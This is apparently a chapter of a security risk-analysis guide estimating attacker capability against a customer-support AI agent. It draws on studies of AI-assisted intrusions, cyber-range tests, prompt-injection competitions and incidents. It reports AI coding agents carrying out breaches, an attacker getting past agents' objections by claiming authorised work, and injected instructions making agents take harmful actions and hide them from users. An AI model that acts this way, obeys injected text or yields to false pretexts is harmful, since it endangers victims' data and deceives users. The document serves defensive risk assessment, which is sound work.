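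### Profiling a threat community

The analyst starts by asking who would gain from the loss. A dishonest customer might want another customer's details, and a criminal group might want to steal the whole database and sell it. These are separate threat communities because they differ in motive, skill, resources and sponsorship.

Motive mainly affects threat event frequency, while skill and resources determine threat capability. Sponsorship affects both frequency and capability. A government or criminal organisation can pay for tools and staff, which raises capability, and can protect attackers from arrest, which makes them more willing to act.

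| | Dishonest customers | Organised data thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Quick fraud against a few people | Selling records in bulk |
| Skill | Can adapt published examples | Have attacked databases before |
| Resources | Spare time and a few hundred dollars | Paid staff, bought tools and several months |
| Sponsorship | None | A criminal group that shares the profits |
| Capability range | 50 to 75 | 70 to 95 |

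The entries are invented, but the capability ranges are the two that gave susceptibilities of about 3% and 64% against this path.

To set such a range, the analyst pictures the weakest and strongest members the group plausibly has and estimates what share of all potential attackers each outranks. Past behaviour helps to set the ends of the range. If members of a group have already exploited a permissions gap like the company's, the top of their range must be at least 70, the rating of that step. News reports are a poor guide to the middle of the range because they mostly cover successful attacks.

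### Percentiles and tiers

Many organisations describe attackers in tiers instead. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) has a five-level table of adversary capability. At the lowest level, an adversary has very limited resources, expertise and opportunities. At the highest, it is well resourced, has very sophisticated expertise and can create its own opportunities for repeated, coordinated attacks. NIST rates intent and targeting in separate tables, much as FAIR separates motive from capability.

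NIST also assigns a range of scores to each level: Very Low is 0 to 4, Low 5 to 20, Moderate 21 to 79, High 80 to 95 and Very High 96 to 100. These scores are not percentiles and don't measure how many attackers belong at each level. An analyst who entered "21 to 79" in FAIR as the capability of a Moderate adversary would get a believable but unfounded susceptibility of about 4% for the support agent's path.

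*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND on the theft of AI models, defines five operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5). Each level specifies roughly how many people and how much time and money are available for an attack.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
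| OC2 | Individual professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The levels rate operations, so the same intelligence service could attack one target at OC4 and another at OC5. An analyst can also check a budget or a team size against evidence more easily than a percentile.

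The analyst must convert a tier to a percentile range before using it in Pr(TCap > RS), and the conversion depends on how many attackers are in each tier. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers: 800 at OC1, 150 at OC2, 45 at OC3 and 5 above that. The OC2 attackers then occupy the 80th to 95th percentiles. If the analyst decides that only 300 of the OC1 amateurs are serious enough to count, the same OC2 attackers occupy the 60th to 90th.

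RAND's scale also assumes that people, time, money and expertise rise together. AI assistance weakens that assumption, because one person with a small budget may now be able to do work that used to take a team of specialists.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Most of the evidence on AI-assisted attackers concerns ordinary servers, cloud accounts and company networks. In most of these cases, the attack didn't involve an AI agent on the victim's side. For the support agent, this evidence is therefore more relevant to finding a gap in the database permissions than to misleading the model.

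The largest data set comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 distinct techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact.

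According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which summarises the study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled only about 20. Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score, so in a linear model it would account for about 8% of the variation in those parts.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but attackers used Claude more for work inside networks they had already entered. Such work was still uncommon. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one system to another, while 560 used it to develop malware.

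Guru and colleagues describe their score as a measure of how concerning a case is and say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the 23-point rise does not show that threat capability grew by the same amount. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it leaves out careful attackers and those who used other companies' models.

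The study's clearest lesson for capability estimates is that a state-sponsored attacker can look unremarkable when judged by a count of techniques. In an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques across 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics. This was similar to many medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

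The group was unusual in how it connected the techniques. It gave Claude Code access to standard security-testing tools and let the agent run the commands, interpret the results and choose the next step, with people intervening only at a few key points. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration. The operation scored 100, the maximum on Anthropic's scale. This does little to validate the scale, because Anthropic published it seven months after disclosing the operation, and one of its three parts gives higher scores for the heavy use of AI that made the case stand out.

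This weakens ISACA's method of listing a group's past techniques and comparing them with the company's controls. The list still shows which obstacles the group has dealt with before, but it gives little idea of how quickly the group can get past all of them one after another.

The techniques are mostly old. According to Paubox, which sells email security to healthcare organisations, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that fewer than 2.5% of observations involved techniques with at most one known precedent. Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of data for that report, so this is not independent confirmation. The finding does suggest that, among the attackers Anthropic caught, AI mainly helped people use known methods rather than invent new ones.

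### Attackers with little skill of their own

Researchers at OALABS, a malware analysis group, studied one such attacker closely. The attacker had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto someone else's server, and the server's owner found the intrusion and gave them the files. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes what the researchers found in more than 1,000 recovered sessions.

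The attacker often typed only a vague order such as "recon this". Claude then researched the target's exposed services, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. The two agents raised only ten policy objections across all the sessions, and the attacker got around most of them by claiming to be doing authorised security work. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies.

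Under the Common Criteria's scheme, this person's own expertise might rate as layman or just above, but the attacks required more. The attacker also used one model for research, programming and data theft, so their skills in these areas were closer to a single general ability than to unrelated skills. For attackers like this, the capability needed to attack the support agent would be closer to 70 than 88.

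The agents did not make up for all of the attacker's weaknesses. The logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any money, and most of the policy objections came when the attacker asked how to profit from the data. The attacker was also bad at hiding, and at one point asked Claude to edit a CV that gave the attacker's full name. The theft was still a loss event for the 14 companies, whether or not the attacker could sell the records. But poor concealment makes detection more likely, and a thief who can't sell the data may do less harm with it.

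The security company CrowdStrike found four more attackers between May and August 2026, all of whom had left their agent frameworks in publicly accessible directories. Mynavi News reports that the least skilled of them had Claude Code carry out intrusions using 819 skills taken from public repositories. This attacker knew little about security but got into government domains and private organisations. According to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, the attacker sometimes had to tell the model to keep trying to get past a defence.

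The other three attackers had built more of their own tools. One, who attacked at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, used a "supervisor" agent to choose each step and an "executor" to carry it out. Another broke into government bodies in two countries. The third, a Russian-speaking group, could start a seven-stage attack with a single command, and stole data about corporate customers from a US software company.

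CrowdStrike concludes, with moderate confidence, that AI agents may be turning basic intrusion into a commodity. It also thinks that within 12 months attackers with little skill could run campaigns as large as those run by organised criminals or state-linked groups. This forecast is about scale, and an attacker can reach many more victims without being able to defeat a stronger defence.

Researchers learned of all these attackers because the attackers were careless. Carelessness also exposed a larger collection of prompt logs studied by Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, which found some attackers using AI to write very sophisticated malicious code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the people in those logs had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models, which are available only through their developers' services.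 Careless attackers are probably over-represented, and so are successful ones, because failed attempts are less likely to make news. The cases prove that people with little skill can breach some companies, but a success rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has counted how many such people tried and failed.

### The cost barrier and the question of autonomy

Attackers need money as well as skill. The Google Threat Intelligence Group surveyed how attackers use AI in the September 2026 edition of its AI Threat Tracker, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the group's finding that the cost of premium models and computing power is one of the primary barriers for attackers who want to use AI.

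Attackers can greatly lower that cost barrier by stealing access to AI models or buying stolen access cheaply. Google's next report, published on 16 November, describes criminals who break into a company's cloud account and run AI models at its expense. In some cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Other criminals resell the stolen access through underground shops. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* gives the advertised prices as $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the units of text a model processes. The attacker in the OALABS case also used stolen copies of Claude.

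Google reported in September that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Ten weeks later it reported a system called exploit_agent. Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, describes the system as finding and exploiting weaknesses without human intervention. It compared versions of popular software from before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed the update. Google found the system on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims.

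The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. Exploit_agent automated two stages, discovery and exploitation. The server also held scripts for working inside a victim's network, but Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that the November report still distinguished such activity from an attack that is autonomous at every stage. Google had reported in September that there was no complete pipeline, and what it described in November was new but still incomplete. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that Google expects attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months.

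Exploit_agent's method depends on published updates. It would be useful against an agent built on popular software that the company had been slow to update. It would not find the gap in the support agent's database permissions, because the company set those permissions itself and there are no public versions to compare. To find it, an attacker would still have to probe the agent, with or without AI help.

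Ready-made tools for attacking widely used systems are already in circulation. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning about ARTEX, an open-source security testing program that criminals have used since at least August. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Google's researchers say such tools currently give up stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces.

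Attackers who work faster with AI can defeat a defence that relies on time. Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the security research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion in which an attacker's agents exploited 50 weaknesses and attack paths in 10 hours. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports his estimate that human attackers would have needed a couple of weeks. If AI cut the four-week attack on the support agent to one week, an attacker could finish between two fortnightly reviews of the permissions. Some of that time may be hard to cut, however, because somebody is more likely to notice faster probing of the agent.

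### Results from cyber ranges

Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises, show how often an attack fails, something criminal cases rarely reveal. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a series of these tests in which a model has to complete a long attack without human help.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
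| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports the Institute's estimate that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covers the May results, which also include Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

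Zero Energy is much harder. It has stronger security controls and, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the 12 runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate on this range is at least 78%.

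The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). An attacker in RAND's amateur category has that much time and money. At the resale prices Google found, the same number of tokens would cost between about $7 and $1,800, though the cheapest offers are probably not for the best models.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. The Institute had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, which a criminal would have to get around. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to alarms. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a step the designers had meant to require.

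Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Institute adds that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

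Comparing models matters as much as measuring success rates when estimating attacker capability. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on a network that its successors beat every time, so an attacker who failed with the older model could succeed with a newer one without becoming more skilled.

### What to change in the estimate

The first change is a wider range, mainly at the top. ITPro reports that Google's researchers assume all threat actors now use AI in some capacity. To show such a general rise, we can assume the scale ranks attackers as they were in January 2026, which keeps the path's resistance strength at 70 to 88.

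If AI assistance could raise the most capable dishonest customers from 75 to 90, the group's range would become 50 to 90 and susceptibility would rise from about 3% to 27.5%. But the higher figure depends on capability being spread evenly across the new range, which would put more than a third of the group above the old maximum of 75. None of the evidence shows that so many attackers have improved so much.

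It is usually better to split the group. Suppose one dishonest customer in five uses AI well enough to perform like the organised data thieves, at 70 to 95, while the rest stay where they were. Susceptibility is then:

0.8 × 2.8% + 0.2 × 64% = 15%

The one-in-five figure is a guess that a single wide range would hide. Stating it lets colleagues challenge it directly and lets the analyst update it as evidence arrives.

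Skill, budget and persistence also need separate entries in the profile. An analyst can record what the group can do unaided, which models and tools it can get, how much it can spend and how many attempts it is likely to make. Two attackers with the same model may have nearly the same skill, but at the Zero Energy median of $168 a run, ten attempts cost $1,680 and 100 cost $16,800. An amateur and a criminal group may then differ mostly in how many attempts they make, which belongs in the count of threat events or the success rate of a campaign. Stealth should also have its own entry, because fast, conspicuous tools raise both the attacker's skill and the chance of detection.

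The estimate should state its date and the models, tools and prices it assumes. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and models released since have beaten that trend. Even at that rate, task length grows about sixfold in a year. This growth does not convert into percentiles, and attackers may take time to get the newest models. But the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests that the analyst should review the estimate whenever a much stronger model becomes available to attackers, rather than wait for an annual review.

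## What tests and real attacks show about the effort required

In two large public competitions, people who attacked AI agents for prize money succeeded about once in every 30 attempts. Such competitions provide much of the evidence on how much work it takes to mislead an agent, but misleading the agent is only the first step in an attack like the one on the support agent. Reports of real attacks cover all the steps but seldom record how much work they took.

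### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an online competition that the security firm Gray Swan hosted from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by getting an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. Participants did not know which of 22 models they were attacking, but they got immediate feedback, so they could revise an attack and try again.

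*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with a harder task. Attackers had to reach the agent through material it was reading, and in most scenarios they also had to make the agent's final reply hide the harmful action from the user.

| | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
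| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | About 29 | About 31 |
| Attempts per participant | About 900 | About 585 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In both competitions, the organisers paid about $86 in prizes per participant, or roughly $3 to $5 per success. These amounts may be a poor measure of how much time participants spent on the attacks.

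Success rates also depend on what the organisers count. In the 2025 competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the published overall rate is 12.7%. The published rate divides successes by user sessions, and a session can presumably include several attempts. By that measure, attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own tests of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). This suggests that instructions hidden in an email are a greater risk to the support agent than a request typed into a chat window. But the comparison is rough, because the two kinds of attack in the competition did not cover the same tasks.

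### Devising an attack and copying one

After the 2025 competition, the organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings after one query per setting, and most did so in nearly all settings after ten. Someone with a collection of working attacks therefore needs much less skill and patience than the people who wrote them.

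Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. One participant's template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. In the 2025 competition, a template that needed only a new harmful request for each use worked in 58% of settings against one of Google's models and 33% against one of Meta's.

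How well an attack works against other models depends on which model it was written for. In the collection studied by Dziemian and colleagues, 44 attacks had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked against Opus 4.5.

The support agent's first step is rated 50 on the assumption that the attacker can adapt published examples. That assumption is safe only if the examples worked against a model at least as resistant as the company's. If they worked only against less resistant ones, the attacker may have to devise something new, and the rating should be higher.

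### Three success rates for one model

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least three published success rates for a single attempt:

- **0.5%** of all attempts in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe.
- **2.5%** when they replayed 2,679 attacks that had already beaten at least one model.
- **4.7%** in Gray Swan's test of very strong attacks, according to The Decoder.

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 of them for an even chance of success at the lowest rate and 15 at the highest. All three rates are for the same model, so most of the difference probably comes from the quality of the attacks. The first rate covers all participants' attempts, including the poor ones, while the other two come from attacks that somebody had already selected.

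Concealment also accounts for part of the difference. Only 23.7% of the attacks that got Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action also met the conditions for the final reply, so the model took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, compared with a published rate of 8.5%.

The right rate depends on when the loss occurs. If the support agent sends out customer records and then admits it, the records are already gone, so the analyst should use the rate for harmful actions. If someone reads the agent's replies before anything leaves the company, an attack that shows in the reply will probably fail, so the lower rate is more accurate.

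In another competition, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), participants attacked ten models protected by five defences, and an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The study's automated attacks needed only to get the agent to complete the attacker's task, so comparing the two success rates directly would understate how effective the human participants were.

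The prizes in that competition also gave people a reason to continue after they had succeeded. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and another participant could take the prize by finding a shorter one. Counting all of the attempts would therefore overestimate the effort needed for a first success.

Attackers in competitions also know more than most real attackers. In the 2026 competition, participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to make the agent take. Someone who emails the support agent would first have to discover such details, and under the Common Criteria, a step that requires this knowledge can receive a considerably higher rating.

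However, participants couldn't adapt an attack to the agent's response within the same conversation, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. A real attacker who can exchange several emails with the agent might succeed more often.

### Results in developers' system cards

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, which is the developer's report on its tests of the model. The card compares several models on a benchmark from Gray Swan. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The scenarios cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

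| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published this comparison, and its models rank in the top five places, though an outside company built the benchmark. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5. At 0.2%, the attacker in the support-agent example would need about 350 emails for a 50% chance of misleading the agent, compared with 35 at the 2% assumed earlier.

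Even 350 may be too few. If attempts were independent, a 3.1% success rate would give the attacker a 38% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, almost twice the 20% that Anthropic reports for Sol. As with the earlier figures for Opus 4.5, this gap suggests that in some scenarios almost every attempt fails.

Newer models have probably raised the requirement further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. An estimate based on any figure in the table therefore needs a date and the name of the model the company runs.

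An analyst can't safely assume that a more capable model is more resistant to attack. Across the 13 models in the 2026 competition, attackers succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The correlation between capability and robustness was also limited in the 2025 competition.

Which of two models resists attacks better can depend on the setting. Opus 5 resists attacks better than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. When the models ran as browser agents without extra safeguards, however, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but only with two additional defences turned on. One scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks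 dangerous actions.

Even with that result, the true success rate could be above zero. If it were 2.3% and the scenarios were independent, an attacker would fail in all 129 about 5% of the time. A skilled attacker who studied the two defences might also write more successful attacks than someone who didn't have them in mind. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt can easily get past defences whose developers had reported no successful attacks.

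Comparing developers is harder than comparing one developer's models. VentureBeat compared what four companies publish about prompt injection and found that they differ even in the kind of safety document they release. Some of the published numbers are scores for guardrail software on a public benchmark, not results from testing a model in a realistic deployment. An analyst who set one company's guardrail score against another's figure for an unprotected model would be comparing different steps of the attack.

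### From success rates to percentiles

The closest equivalent to resistance strength in a competition is the share of participants who fail, but competitions usually report the share of attempts that fail, which can be very different.

Suppose 100 people make 100 attempts each and succeed 300 times in total, a success rate of 3%. If ten people succeeded 30 times each and the rest never did, the defence withstood 90 of the 100 people, and its resistance strength for a campaign of 100 attempts would be 90. If everyone succeeded three times, the resistance strength would be 0, because each person got through at least once.

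In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The other 24 required more than anyone who tried could manage with the time and attempts they put in. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one participant succeeded in each of the 37 scenarios, so none required more capability than the most capable participant had.

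These percentiles would still rank attackers only among people who enter such competitions. Participants probably know more about how to mislead models than the average dishonest customer, while organised data thieves may have more time and expect a much larger reward. Before using a competition result in FAIR, the analyst has to estimate where the participants would fall among all potential attackers. The organisers could make that easier by recording each participant's experience and the hours they spent before their first success.

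The competition results also apply mainly to one step of the path. In the tool-use scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a language model simulated the tools' responses or the organisers prepared them in advance. For the support agent, the results can therefore inform the rating of 50 for the first step but not the rating of 70 for fetching the records, which depends on real database permissions.

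Other papers, such as *SynChain* and *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent would carry an attack through several stages. They measured how often the attack worked, but a success rate alone can't show whether a beginner could have prepared the same attack.

### What studies assume about attackers

Research papers usually describe an attacker by access instead of skill. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, review 274 papers on the use of agents in security, attacks on agents and defences for them. They distinguish three levels of access to the model:

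- **Black-box:** the attacker can send inputs and see outputs.
- **Gray-box:** the attacker also has partial knowledge, such as the agent's instructions or a description of its tools.
- **White-box:** the attacker can examine the model's internal parameters.

Most of the attacks they review succeed with black-box access, meaning the attacker does not need inside information or a copy of the model. In the Common Criteria's terms, knowledge of the target would often score 0 points. That score does not indicate how much expertise or time an attacker needs. Participants in the 2026 competition all had the same access, yet a few were far more successful than the others.

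The access a study gives the attacker can also leave out a whole step of the attack. Shahriar and colleagues list further powers that studies may grant, such as writing to the agent's memory or controlling one of its tools. A study that starts with the attacker in control of a tool measures only what happens afterwards. An analyst who uses its success rate has to add the step of gaining that control and rate its difficulty.

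About half of the attacks in the survey are specific to agents. Another two in five either work unchanged on ordinary language models or become stronger when the model is part of an agent. People who know how to manipulate chatbots can therefore use much of that skill against agents, so the pool of capable attackers is larger than one would expect from how new agents are.

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) started with 66 studies published from 2022 to 2026 and selected 22 that tested a real attack on an agent and released material such as code or data. They recorded each selected study's assumptions about the attacker. They also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten came from the same 22 studies, so the two sets are not independent evidence.

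The studies Baek and colleagues selected concentrate on attacks on an agent's reasoning, memory and tools, mostly in single-agent systems. They focus less on attacks that persist or develop over a long time, where combining steps matters most. Baek and colleagues stress that research as a whole may not have the same gaps.

They also found few tests of defences against attackers who adapt. A defence tested only against fixed attacks may look stronger than it is, and an analyst who relied on such a test would set resistance strength too high.

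Their classification records where an attack enters, what it affects and which security property it violates, but not the order of events, so an analyst also can't determine the execution path from it. A study of a one-step attack and a study of a five-step attack could have the same labels.

### Three attacks through agents, and what they demanded

The Instagram takeovers are the closest recorded example of an easy path. Attackers used Meta's support bot to take over roughly 20,000 accounts in almost seven weeks. That averages about 400 a day, so they can't have put much skilled work into each account. The hardest stage was probably discovering that the recovery tool would send reset links to unverified addresses. After that, the same method worked on any account without two-factor authentication.

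In EchoLeak, too, most of the effort probably went into discovery. The researchers had to find text that Microsoft Copilot would act on and a way to get the data out. After that, the attack needed only a single email. No real attack is known, so the case shows only that those researchers could find the path, not how many criminals could have found it.

MITRE studied a group of incidents involving OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. The team matched the incidents to ATLAS, diagrammed the flow of the attacks and identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*).

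A chokepoint is useful to a defender because blocking it closes many paths at once, but it is not necessarily the hardest step for an attacker. Attackers may all use the same technique because it is easy. To judge the capability required, the analyst needs to know what happened to attackers who met a defence at that point. If they found another way around, they did not need the technique, and blocking it may hardly change the capability required.

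### The Binance theft

The theft of more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was a much longer operation. Binance published an initial report on 3 November. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes its list of the attackers' techniques, which includes "compromised internal AI tooling". The table draws on that article, The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026).

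| Date | What the attackers did | What it seems to have demanded |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got an engineer to install a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software | A convincing fake and a way to put it in front of the right people |
| September | Ran a fake recruitment process, including an online meeting, and got a second engineer to download malicious code as an assignment | Patience and skill at deception |
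| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet engineers' computers | Hard to rate without knowing how they used the tool |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a script inside Binance's systems and authorise transfers | Specialist knowledge of Binance's systems and of several cryptocurrencies |

The last stage probably demanded the most technical skill. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. They also used a feature of the Ethereum network so that they could still transfer funds after Binance halted withdrawals. Preparing this takes different skills from running a fake job interview, so a single rating for the whole path would hide how much the stages differ.

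None of these accounts explains how the attackers used the AI tool. The attackers may have misled it with hidden instructions, a kind of prompt injection, or they may have operated it normally with the engineer's own permissions. If they operated it normally, they needed little for this step beyond the computer they already controlled, and a model more resistant to injection would not have stopped them. The tool was part of the route either way, but the theft is poor evidence of how hard agents are to mislead.

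Binance detected the June intrusion, replaced the computer and changed the stolen credentials, so in FAIR's terms it was a threat event without a loss. But the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who else worked on the wallets, which made the October attack easier. An analyst who recorded June as a failure and October as a separate success would miss this connection.

According to The Block, Binance also blocked 57 attacks in 2026 that it suspected were linked to North Korea, many of them using similar tactics. One success in 58 campaigns would put susceptibility at 1.7%, with a 90% range of roughly 0.1% to 8%. The true number of campaigns is uncertain, because some of the 57 may have been parts of a longer operation and Binance can't count attacks it never noticed. Low susceptibility did little to limit the risk, because the theft averages more than $100 million per campaign across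 all 58, before any recovery of the money.

Responsibility for the theft is disputed. Financial Express' *'Political provocation': North Korea hits back at FBI's $6B Binance hack allegations* quotes a 31 October statement in which the FBI blames North Korea and calls the operation TraderTraitor. *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, reports that Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, dismissed the accusation as "a trite provocation". It also quotes President Trump, who told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," but said investigators could still determine that it was.

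The capability estimate depends on who carried out the theft. A theft by a state-sponsored group would only confirm that such a group can complete this path, which few analysts would have doubted. If a less capable group did it, many more attackers might be able to repeat it.

Even a state-sponsored attack may need only a small team. Glavcom's *Північна Корея заперечила причетність до злому Binance на $6 млрд*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that TraderTraitor may have only about ten members. Ten people working for months matches the team size and duration of an operation at the third of RAND's five levels, which also covers criminal syndicates. The members may be unusually skilled, and they may get help from the thousands of other hackers who reportedly work for North Korea. But the team size and time alone would not prevent organised criminals from carrying out such an attack.

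### Capability used and capability needed

A successful attack shows that the attacker had enough capability for the path they took, but that path may have required much less. When a capable and persistent attacker fails, the path they tried probably requires more capability than they had.

The table applies this to the support agent, whose path has an estimated requirement between the 70th and 88th percentiles. It assumes that the attackers tried the same path against the same defences.

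| What happens | Effect on the estimate of 70 to 88 |
|---|---|
| An attacker at the 95th percentile succeeds | Almost none, because the estimate already allows for this |
| An attacker at the 95th percentile fails after a long campaign | The requirement is probably higher, or the path is closed |
| An attacker at the 60th percentile succeeds | The requirement is probably 60 or lower, unless the attacker was very lucky |
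| An attacker at the 60th percentile fails | Almost none |

News reports mostly describe successes by highly capable attackers, which do little to narrow the estimate. A company can get more useful evidence by having a junior tester attack its agent first and bringing in an expert only if the junior tester fails. If the expert also fails after a serious effort, the company has better grounds for rating the required capability as high than any published incident can provide.

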